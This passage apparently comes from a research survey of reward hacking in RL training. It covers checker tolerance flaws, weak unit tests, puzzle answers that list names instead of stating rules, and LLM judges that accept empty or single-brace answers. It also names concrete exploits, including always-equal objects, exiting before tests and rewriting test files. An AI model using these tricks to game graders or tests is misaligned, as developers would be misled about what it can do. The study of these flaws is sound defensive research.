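Xin's results show how much a reported score can depend on the checker's settings. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, partly because the plain-expression one isn't designed to read much LaTeX. When the answer was inside a box, acceptance ranged from 0% to 75% across three of the checkers, and for scientific notation it ranged from 0% to 100%. Each program worked as designed, but researchers rarely report which configuration produced their published results.

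Xin also found false positives that begin at an exact threshold. The cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, which is a reasonable allowance for rounding. One is exactly 0.01% of 10,000, so when Xin added one to each stored answer, the cascade accepted every resulting wrong answer if the stored answer was at least 10,000 and rejected every one if it was smaller. The false positive rate over all 1,287 cases was 16%, which is an average of 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. The flaw is probably hard for a policy to exploit, since an answer has to be almost right to benefit, but it could hide off-by-one errors, which are common in counting problems.

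### Wrong programs that pass the tests

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Like a database assertion, it covers only what its author thought to check. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list, and all three tests use lists of positive numbers. A program that starts from zero and keeps any larger number will pass every time the policy writes it, although it returns zero for a list of negative numbers.

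*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how gaps in a test suite affect training. MBPP, a public set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more for each. Zhang trained two sets of policies that differed only in which suite supplied the reward. Both used the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder, the same 250 tasks, GRPO with groups of eight, 400 steps and five runs. Before seeing any results, Zhang registered the main comparison and specified that a difference in final ability of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as minor.

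The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained on the extra tests. On 292 tasks that neither group had trained on, the policies trained on the extra tests were 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The extra tests also graded this comparison, so any bias probably favoured the policies trained on them, which makes it more convincing that the gap is small. The weak tests inflated the training reward but did not measurably harm what the policies learned.

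Some of the inflation came from errors in the extra test suite, which had 35 times as many tests as the original. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, some of which rejected correct code, used inputs that the task had ruled out, or required a convention that the task never stated. The 48% estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. The confirmed share had been 69% under the first version of the audit rules and 60% under the second.

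In about 12% of the groups in which any program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra ones. GRPO's false positives affect training most in such groups, because all the positive advantage goes to suspect code. Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also sampled the models before training and found that they already produced the same wrong outputs on most of the tasks with persistent errors. On the task with the most such errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models were already making and didn't lead them to make new ones.

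A likely reason is that each gap was specific to one task. Code that ignores negative numbers is rewarded on one problem but not on the next, so the policy has no general strategy to learn. The result may not hold for larger models or longer programs. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models for 800 steps each and again found no growth, although the test could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them.

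Some exploits transfer between tasks, and Zhang lists several that other researchers have studied. A program can return an object that compares as equal to anything, which satisfies any assertion that checks it against an expected value. It can exit before the tests run, which may lead the grading program to record no failure. An agent with access to the test files can rewrite them. A policy that learns one of these tricks can use it on every task whose grader has the same weakness, much as it could reuse a phrase that earns undeserved credit from an LLM judge.

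### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a similar shortcut that requires no tampering. They used SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker runs the rule on the puzzle's facts and accepts it if it picks out every eastbound train and no westbound one.

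The rule "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, train 7 goes east" also passes. It gives the right label to every train in the puzzle, but it explains nothing and can't label a new train. Some models wrote such lists openly, while others disguised them as rules, for instance by stating that a train goes east if it contains car 0_1 or any of several other named cars.

To separate the lists from real rules, the team also ran each answer on a copy of the puzzle with new names for every train and car but the same colours, lengths and directions. A rule about red cars works equally well on the copy, while a list of train names fails because those names no longer exist. An answer that passes on the original but fails on the copy is therefore a shortcut. As in Xin's audit, the comparison needs no labels.

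The team gave each model 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, took the shortcut on 368 of them, and the full GPT-5 took it on 4. GPT-5-mini took it on none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at the middle setting and just over 80 at the highest. More than 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. The eight models that the team classed as trained without verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o and three Ministral models, never took it.

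The comparison between models is limited evidence about training. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains its models, so the classification of the GPT models is presumed. Two models from the open Olmo 3 family also took no shortcuts, although they are publicly known to have been trained with such rewards. The later Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13 shortcuts. This is consistent with longer training exposing the weakness, but 13 is a small number and comes from one model.

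A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on these puzzles twice, once with the original checker as the reward and once with the check on renamed puzzles. In the run with the original checker, the reward and performance on the renamed puzzles rose together for about 250 steps. The reward then kept climbing while performance on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. In the other run the gap stayed near zero. With only one run for each checker, the exact timing and size of the gap are uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

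Zhang's weak tests and this weak checker both accepted wrong work, but only the checker clearly changed the policy's behavior. This fits the distinction between errors scattered across outputs and errors tied to something the policy can learn. Listing the trains is a single habit that works on every puzzle, and it is most useful on puzzles the policy can't solve legitimately.

Even with the renamed puzzles, a model could pass both checks by giving a list. The renaming leaves colours and lengths alone, so the model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of features and join the descriptions with "or". This would work as long as no westbound train fitted one of the descriptions. A limit on the length of the rule would make this harder.

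### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak

Test suites for larger programming tasks often both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and which became a standard measure of coding ability, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a bug report and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes all the tests. It doesn't see the tests, which mostly come from the developers who made the original fix.

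OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems in the benchmark that the company's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the original fix that the bug report never mentioned. The tests for one problem, from the code-checking tool Pylint, import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name for this function crashes before the tests begin. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the report didn't ask for. One problem from the algebra library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three, because the original developer fixed all three together. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

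OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed problems may have accounted for most of the apparent room for improvement.

A model can pass an over-strict test if it has memorised the original fix. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which shows that this material was in their training data. The tests for one problem from the web framework Django require an `edit_only` parameter that isn't specified in the description. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that such a parameter existed. The false negative rate of an over-strict test therefore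 depends on what a model has memorised, so comparisons between models partly measure memorisation instead of skill.

An audit of failures finds few weak tests, because a weak test makes a problem easier to pass and so keeps it out of the sample. Finding weak tests requires examining solutions that passed. According to Xin, Rajan did this for SWE-bench Verified and found that in 28.5% of tasks, at least one demonstrably wrong patch passes the tests. This isn't a false positive rate, which would depend on how often models write such patches.

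OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five software engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%).

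This time the categories included tests too weak to check the requested feature. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category, while the engineers chose it most often for 9.4%. The other categories were over-strict tests, instructions that left out something the tests required, and instructions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests. This may be because a sensible solution that fails is an obvious sign of an over-strict test, while a weak test produces a pass that nobody has a reason to question.

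Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, which leaves about 144 unsolved, so they must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents judged broken. Only about 30 of those 200 had weak tests as their main flaw, so the models evidently also passed some tasks with strict tests or poor instructions, by guessing what the tests required or perhaps by remembering it. A developer therefore can't recover the true score by adding 30 points or by treating the broken tasks as failures. It is safer to remove those tasks and score the models again.

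### Finding the error before the policy does

A developer can reproduce a program's grading error with the same input, trace it to a line of code and correct that line. The developer can then run the new version on every stored output and list the verdicts that changed. An LLM judge has no such line to correct. Several of the flaws in this section need only small repairs, such as deleting a trailing full stop before comparing answers, or requiring exact equality when the stored answer is a whole number. In Zhang's experiment, repairing the tests of 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, though some of those repairs belong in the extra tests.

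A rule added to stop a checker from rejecting correct answers can make it accept wrong ones. The tolerance that let 10,001 pass for 10,000, for example, was meant to allow harmless rounding. Each rule that loosens a matcher needs testing on wrong answers as well as right ones.

A developer also has to know that the error exists. Before training, Zhang looked for weak tests by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running them against both suites. This small audit was a good predictor of which tasks would give undeserved reward. On the 77 tasks it flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. But training produced far more programs than the audit had, and these exposed weak tests in 74 tasks that the audit had not flagged. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes a more aggressive search, which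 runs a checker on a large number of generated outputs before training starts.

The reward curve doesn't show which errors the audit missed, because it counts undeserved rewards the same as deserved ones. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) argue mathematically that the information available during this kind of training is generally not enough to detect which accepted answers are wrong. They propose checking some of the answers independently and using the results to correct the updates. In their experiments, including one with a language model, checking only part of the output reduced the accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

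## LLM judges that compare an answer with a reference

A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, so a reference-based judge avoids many of the false negatives that answer matchers produce. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested graders on VerifyBench, a public set of answers with human labels. The rule-based checker Math-Verify graded 67% of the answers correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded 94% correctly.

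Many LLM judges that compare an answer with a reference accept responses that contain no answer at all, and in several experiments the policy learned to write such responses. This happens even though the task looks easier than other kinds of judging, since the judge only has to decide whether two answers agree and doesn't have to know the answer or assess the writing.

### What the judge is given

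The judge's prompt usually contains the question, the reference answer, the policy's response and instructions for comparing them. The prompt in *Vero* (2026), an open recipe for training models to reason about images, tells the judge to accept any valid variation of the reference, since it may not be the only right answer. Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt tells the judge to compare only the final answers, ignore differences in formatting, and print a single word, YES or NO. The judge must also print NO if the response is unclear or incomplete.

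Some developers break the comparison into steps. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026), the judge identifies the type of answer, extracts the answer from the response, restates the reference as a full sentence, and compares the two using a method suited to the answer type. The paper presents this as a way to reduce the variance of the verdicts, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong in ways that a policy can exploit. The extraction step may help with such errors, since it can reveal that the response contains no answer.

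### How often judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. After training, the team gave the policy 5,000 other questions, and 94% of its responses consisted only of the heading "Thought Process:". Most of the others also announced a solution without giving one. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

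To find out how common the flaw was, the team paired each of ten responses with no content with 18,252 questions from five benchmarks. Four of the responses were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were words that introduce a solution, in English and three other languages. Three of the benchmarks cover mathematics: GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic), the harder MATH set and four decades of AIME competition problems. The other two cover a range of subjects. None of the responses answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

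The table gives each judge's average false positive rate, its highest rate for a single response on a single benchmark, and its accuracy on VerifyBench. The last four judges are smaller models that developers fine-tuned for grading.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
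| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

VerifyBench accuracy is a poor predictor of how often a judge accepts empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 scored within a point of each other on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of the empty answers and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12%. These rates are averages, and a judge's rate can vary widely between kinds of question. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on one of the multi-subject sets and 28% on AIME problems. GPT-4o accepted 22% on GSM8K and less than 4% on AIME. A developer who tests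 a judge on one kind of question therefore learns little about how it will behave on another.

Blocking the ten responses would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases close in meaning to the English openers and tried six of them on GPT-4o, which accepted them at average rates of 5% to 26%, depending on the benchmark.

### Why an answer with no content can pass

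The leading explanation is that the judge solves the question itself, compares its own answer rather than the policy's response with the reference, and prints YES because the two match. Zhao and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this occasionally, and they suspect that other large models tend to do the same. That would fit their results for Qwen2.5 models, where the false positive rate was fairly low at 7 and 14 billion parameters and higher at 32 and 72 billion, because the larger models can solve more of the questions.

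If this explanation is right, a judge that isn't given the question should accept fewer empty answers. The team repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B, including only the reference and the response in the prompt.

| Benchmark | False positive rate with the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% |
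| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The drop on the first four benchmarks strongly supports the explanation, but self-solving can't be the whole cause. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the judge still accepted half of the empty answers when it had no question to solve. LLaMA3-8B accepted 82% of the empty answers to AIME problems, though a model of that size can probably solve very few of those problems.

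A transcript published by Huang and colleagues points to a second route. The problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference was 0.3, and the policy's entire answer was an opening brace. In its reasoning, the judge described this answer as a set containing only 0.3, then concluded that such a set is equivalent to the number. It had completed the unfinished answer with the reference. A judge can do this without solving the problem or even seeing it. In an audit reported in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not shown the questions, yet it accepted an opening brace as the right answer to 69% of 471 mathematics problems.

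Leaving out the question, as Zhao and colleagues recommend when grading mathematics, won't protect every judge. Without the question, a judge may also misgrade answers that are right only in context, such as a bare "45" for π/4.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict doesn't reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues had four judges reason step by step five times and took each judge's majority verdict. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 67% to 51%, and the two LLaMA judges improved on nearly every benchmark, but Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 13% to 40%. On GSM8K, the smaller Qwen model's rate rose from 13% to 88%. Self-solving could explain this jump, since a 7-billion-parameter model can solve most primary-school problems if it has room to work them out. The experiment added reasoning and voting together, so it doesn't show the effect of either alone. Voting generally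 removes errors that vary between samples, but five samples from one judge are likely to share its systematic errors.

### Retraining a judge on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove this weakness by training a new judge. They started with 160,000 answers from an earlier project, which Qwen2.5-72B had marked right or wrong, and added 20,000 examples of their own. To make these, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which typically just states what the problem asks for. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers and checked that none matched the ten test responses. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined data to produce Master-RM-7B.

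The new judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers, including ones made of punctuation, which its extra training examples didn't contain. It didn't become too strict either, since its agreement with human graders on 500 ordinary answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90) was about the same as GPT-4o's.

Most of the drop in the average false positive rate occurred without the truncated answers. Multi-sub RM, the judge from the earlier project, was fine-tuned from the same model on the same 160,000 graded answers, without the additions. Its average false positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model before fine-tuning, though the fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt, which may account for part of the drop. Adding the truncated answers lowered the average by only one more percentage point, but it cut the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. For a judge that will serve as a reward, the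 highest rate matters more than the average, because a policy that finds the empty answer the judge accepts most often can use it every time.

Zhao and colleagues tested the new judge only on fixed responses. They didn't train a policy against it, so their results don't show whether a policy would find another kind of worthless answer that the judge accepts.

### Rechecking the answers that a rule rejects

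Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B policies with GRPO against several judges. The Hugging Face rule-based checker graded every answer first. An LLM judge then graded only the answers that the checker had rejected, and it could overturn the rejection.

The first judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training in grading. Among the answers the checker had rejected, it accepted about half of the correct ones (a recall of 0.49), and about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. The policy trained with both the checker and this judge still averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with the checker alone and 41.0% before training. Adding the judge made training take about 26% longer.

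An earlier version of the paper reported 58.3% and 55.1% for the same two runs. The revision scores one small competition, AMC 2023, over 32 attempts per question instead of one, so the average depends less on luck.

The team then fine-tuned the small judge, aiming to make it more concise. They collected eight answers to each of 1,000 questions from a strong reasoning model and had GPT-4o label them. The judge graded these answers repeatedly, and the team kept the gradings that agreed with GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on about 20,000 such gradings made the judge more accurate. Recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%.

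The improved judge was worse as a reward. Huang and colleagues tracked real progress by having GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint. The reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment for about 450 steps, then jumped while GPT-4o's assessment did not. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters. Its benchmark scores fell, and the run eventually collapsed.

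The same thing happened on two more datasets, after about 400 steps on the mathematics set Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on the general science set WebInstruct-Verified. The table compares the fine-tuned judge with General-Verifier, another 1.5-billion-parameter judge that its developers had fine-tuned on many subjects. Every score comes from the run's best checkpoint, so the exploited runs ended with lower scores than the table shows.

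| Training data and test | Untrained | Checker alone | Checker, then General-Verifier | Checker, then the team's fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, science test GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Adding the fine-tuned judge produced a worse policy than using the checker alone in two of the three cases, and on science questions the policy did no better than the untrained model. Adding General-Verifier helped in all three cases. On DeepScaleR, however, it did no better than the untuned judge, even though its recall on rejected answers was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the untuned judge.

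Empty answers still reach the judge when a rule-based checker runs first. The checker correctly rejects an answer that is only a symbol, but every rejected answer then goes to the judge. The judge can only change a zero to a one, so its mistakes at this stage either reward a wrong answer or leave a correct one rejected.

### Why better accuracy came with worse robustness

Huang and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on genuine attempts to solve the problems, which almost always contain an answer. A judge can become more accurate on such attempts while also becoming more likely to accept a lone symbol, and this test wouldn't detect the change. The fine-tuning data had the same gap, because it consisted of genuine attempts by a strong model. It had no examples to train the judge to reject an empty answer, which was the purpose of the truncated examples in Zhao and colleagues' data.

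Huang and colleagues measured the weakness directly by writing thirteen kinds of worthless answer, from single symbols to unsupported claims of being correct, and trying each kind on 471 problems. The untuned judge accepted 12.3% of these answers, and the fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8%.

Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the problem, because the two judges also had different prompts. The untuned judge's prompt included the reference and the answer but not the question, and it had an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned judge's prompt added the question and didn't mention nonsense. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that adding the question can by itself raise the false positive rate. Testing both judges with both prompts would show how much the fine-tuning and the prompt each contributed.

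The most robust judges in the probe were two versions of xVerify, a family of models fine-tuned to check answers, which accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of the worthless answers. Huang and colleagues then used the larger, 3-billion-parameter version as the second grader in a training run. Over 550 steps, the measured reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.9% to 21.7%.

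xVerify prints its verdict immediately, while the other judges in the study reason first. Huang and colleagues think this explains much of the difference. A judge that reasons takes the policy's answer as material for its argument, so an answer that claims to be verified, or a symbol that looks like the start of a set, can send the argument in the wrong direction.

Other results make this explanation less convincing, because they show that leaving out the reasoning isn't enough to make a judge robust. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, Qwen2.5-72B also had to print its verdict immediately, and it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. In Huang and colleagues' probe, the same model reasoned first and accepted only 0.4% of single symbols and 1.2% of all the worthless answers. The probe's prompt contained no question and included an instruction to reject nonsense, which probably mattered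 more than whether the judge reasoned.

xVerify's robustness may instead come from its training data, about 190,000 examples from several benchmarks. The fine-tuned judges in Zhao and colleagues' test that printed an immediate verdict, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM, were also robust. To separate the two causes, someone would have to fine-tune one model on the same graded answers with and without reasoning, and then train policies against both versions.

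### Which flaw a policy finds

A developer who knows which worthless answers a judge accepts doesn't know from this which of them a policy will learn to write. The untuned judge in Huang and colleagues' experiments accepted almost a quarter of the single-symbol answers in the probe, but the policy never exploited it. Fine-tuning reduced the judge's acceptance rate for random text from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet random text was one of the two things the policy ended up writing.

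Lyu and colleagues propose that the answer depends on the policy as well as the judge. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewards it can be expected to earn in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here *N* is the number of responses in a step, *p* is the share of the untrained policy's responses that consist of the pattern, and *f* is the judge's false positive rate on that pattern. Egashira and colleagues had found that a similar product mattered for errors they built into a checker, whereas Lyu and colleagues used errors that real judges already made.

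In one of their runs, with 256 responses per step, the policy wrote a lone opening brace 2.46% of the time and a bare opener 0.66% of the time. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted the brace on 69% of problems and the opener on 86%. Multiplying the number of responses by both rates gives an exposure of 4.3 rewarded responses per step for the brace and 1.5 for the opener. The policy exploited the brace first, from step 40, even though the judge accepted the opener more often.

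In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with whole-number answers, in 36 runs of 300 steps each. The seven judges included the fine-tuned and untuned judges from Huang and colleagues' work. A hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were actually correct. Before each run, the team calculated the exposure of 14 patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

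Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses contained a pattern from any of the 14 families. To seed the patterns, the team took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with worthless ones that used the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the shares, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This let the team vary how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing the judge.

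Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false positive rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy wrote it. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs, and it was the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. In 5 runs it was highest on neither measure.

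Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false positive rate in predicting whether a policy will exploit a given pattern at all, which is an easier question. Lyu and colleagues paired exploited patterns with unexploited ones across the runs with their four main judges. The exploited pattern had the higher exposure in 97.4% of pairs and the higher false positive rate in 93.7%. A developer who knows only what the judge accepts can therefore rule out most patterns.

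Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps in the main runs, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation. According to the team's fitted curve, a pattern with an exposure of 2 would take hold at about step 140 and one with an exposure of 4 at about step 70.

These numbers help explain why Huang and colleagues' more accurate judge was the one that failed. On the same 471 problems, the fine-tuned judge accepted an opening brace 63% of the time and an opener 61% of the time, compared with 13% and 37% for the untuned judge. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three of Lyu and colleagues' runs and the untuned judge in one of three. Each pair of runs started from the same policy, so the difference must come from the judges or their prompts, which again differed.

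### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy on a hard set and an easy set of problems. Before training, the policy solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times. All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy set.

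Because of GRPO's normalisation, an accepted answer earned an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The overall acceptance rate also affects whether training makes a worthless answer more or less common. On easy problems, the judges accepted 61 to 67% of all responses early in training, so a worthless answer that they accept half the time does worse than average and becomes rarer. On hard problems, they accepted only 19 to 23% of responses, so the same answer does much better than average. A score that accounts for this comparison with the average predicted exploitation slightly better than exposure did. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which may have contributed to the contrast.

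Developers often prefer to train on hard problems because the policy learns little from easy ones. Answer matchers also reject the most correct answers on hard problems, which is a common reason for adding a judge. A judge that accepts empty answers therefore does the most damage on hard problems, where developers are most likely to use one.

### What exposure can't predict

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it applies to the first pattern the policy exploits and is of little use for later ones. In the run with the brace and the opener, the opener began to spread ten steps after the brace and had replaced it by the end. Once nearly every response in a group is a brace, the pattern that the judge accepts more often has the advantage, as long as the policy still writes it occasionally.

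Blocking a known pattern helps little, for the same reason. The team repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

Lyu and colleagues also made predictions for runs they hadn't yet started. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of four repeats with one pattern blocked. Six further runs used policies with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern, while either the false positive rate or the policy's own habits predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

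The evidence is narrow because it comes from one small policy, and the 12 runs that showed exploitation in the main experiment started from only three versions of it. In those versions, worthless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would knowingly allow. Three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first than about how likely an ordinary policy is to exploit one.

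Policies in larger runs have found such flaws without seeding, both in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues and in those of Huang and colleagues. Scale may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues. If their policy had written worthless answers as rarely as the small unseeded policy did, about one would still have appeared in each step. This comparison is rough, because the policies were different and a single reward has less influence in a larger batch.

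### Newer judges

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Lyu and colleagues also audited two open models released in 2026, using the same 471 problems and a prompt without the question. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly everything except an opening brace, which it accepted on 84.7% of problems. The next most successful pattern, an opener, worked on 3.2%. The model's average false positive rate over all 14 patterns is only about 6%, so the average alone would not show that one pattern works most of the time.

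Qwen3.8-27B accepted the opener on 1.5% of problems, a single affirmative word on 0.4%, and none of the other patterns. Even with the policy that wrote these two patterns most often, each would have been rewarded at most 0.17 times per step, or about 50 times over a full run. In the main experiment, each pattern that took hold had been rewarded at least 234 times beforehand. The team considered exploitation so unlikely that they didn't train against this judge.

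Researchers had published these patterns by 2025, so the developers of newer models may have trained them to reject such answers. A low false positive rate on the 14 patterns is good evidence that a policy won't succeed with those patterns, but weaker evidence about answers that nobody has tested. Lyu and colleagues expect that larger policies may find untested answers that fool the judge. Their audit takes little work to repeat, since 4,000 responses from the starting policy, about 5% of what one of their training runs produces, were enough to estimate how often it wrote each pattern. Before training starts, a developer could also read a sample of those responses, look for short or empty answers that fit no known pattern, and run the judge on those answers.

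## How length, format, tone and authorship affect a judge's score

A judge that grades advice on a cover letter has no reference answer to compare it with. Its score may depend partly on the answer's length, format, confidence of tone, position in the prompt and which model wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the 2023 paper introducing MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots, found that LLM judges often agreed with people but had biases related to position, length and their own writing. These biases can influence training because a policy can learn to change the length, format and tone of its answers.

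### Measuring a presentation effect

The most direct test is to change one feature of an answer, such as adding bold headings, while keeping the content fixed, and have the judge grade both versions. If the version with headings scores 0.4 points higher on average over many answers, the headings caused the difference. With a pairwise judge, the researcher presents the two versions in both orders and counts how often the judge picks the one with headings. A judge unaffected by headings would pick it half the time.

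It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. A longer version usually adds some information, and a more confident version may make different claims. Even a small edit can give misleading results. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in which a judge sees a factual answer with and without a bullet in front of it and chooses the more faithful version. The paper notes that the result depends on the length of the answer. The two versions also appear in a fixed order, so a preference for one position could be mistaken for a preference about bullets.

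Researchers can also fit a regression to comparisons they already have, predicting the judge's choices from the length and formatting of the answers and the identity of the models. This doesn't require rewriting the answers, but it finds only associations. A long answer may win because it is long or because it covers more.

### Adjusting a win rate for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used such a regression to correct a popular leaderboard. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and has a judge compare each answer with a baseline model's answer. (The judge and the baseline were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo.) The model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The regression predicts this probability from three terms:

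$$P(\text{win}) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub> is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the middle term, ℓ<sub>m</sub> and ℓ<sub>b</sub> are the lengths of the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of their difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects this model's wins. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other.

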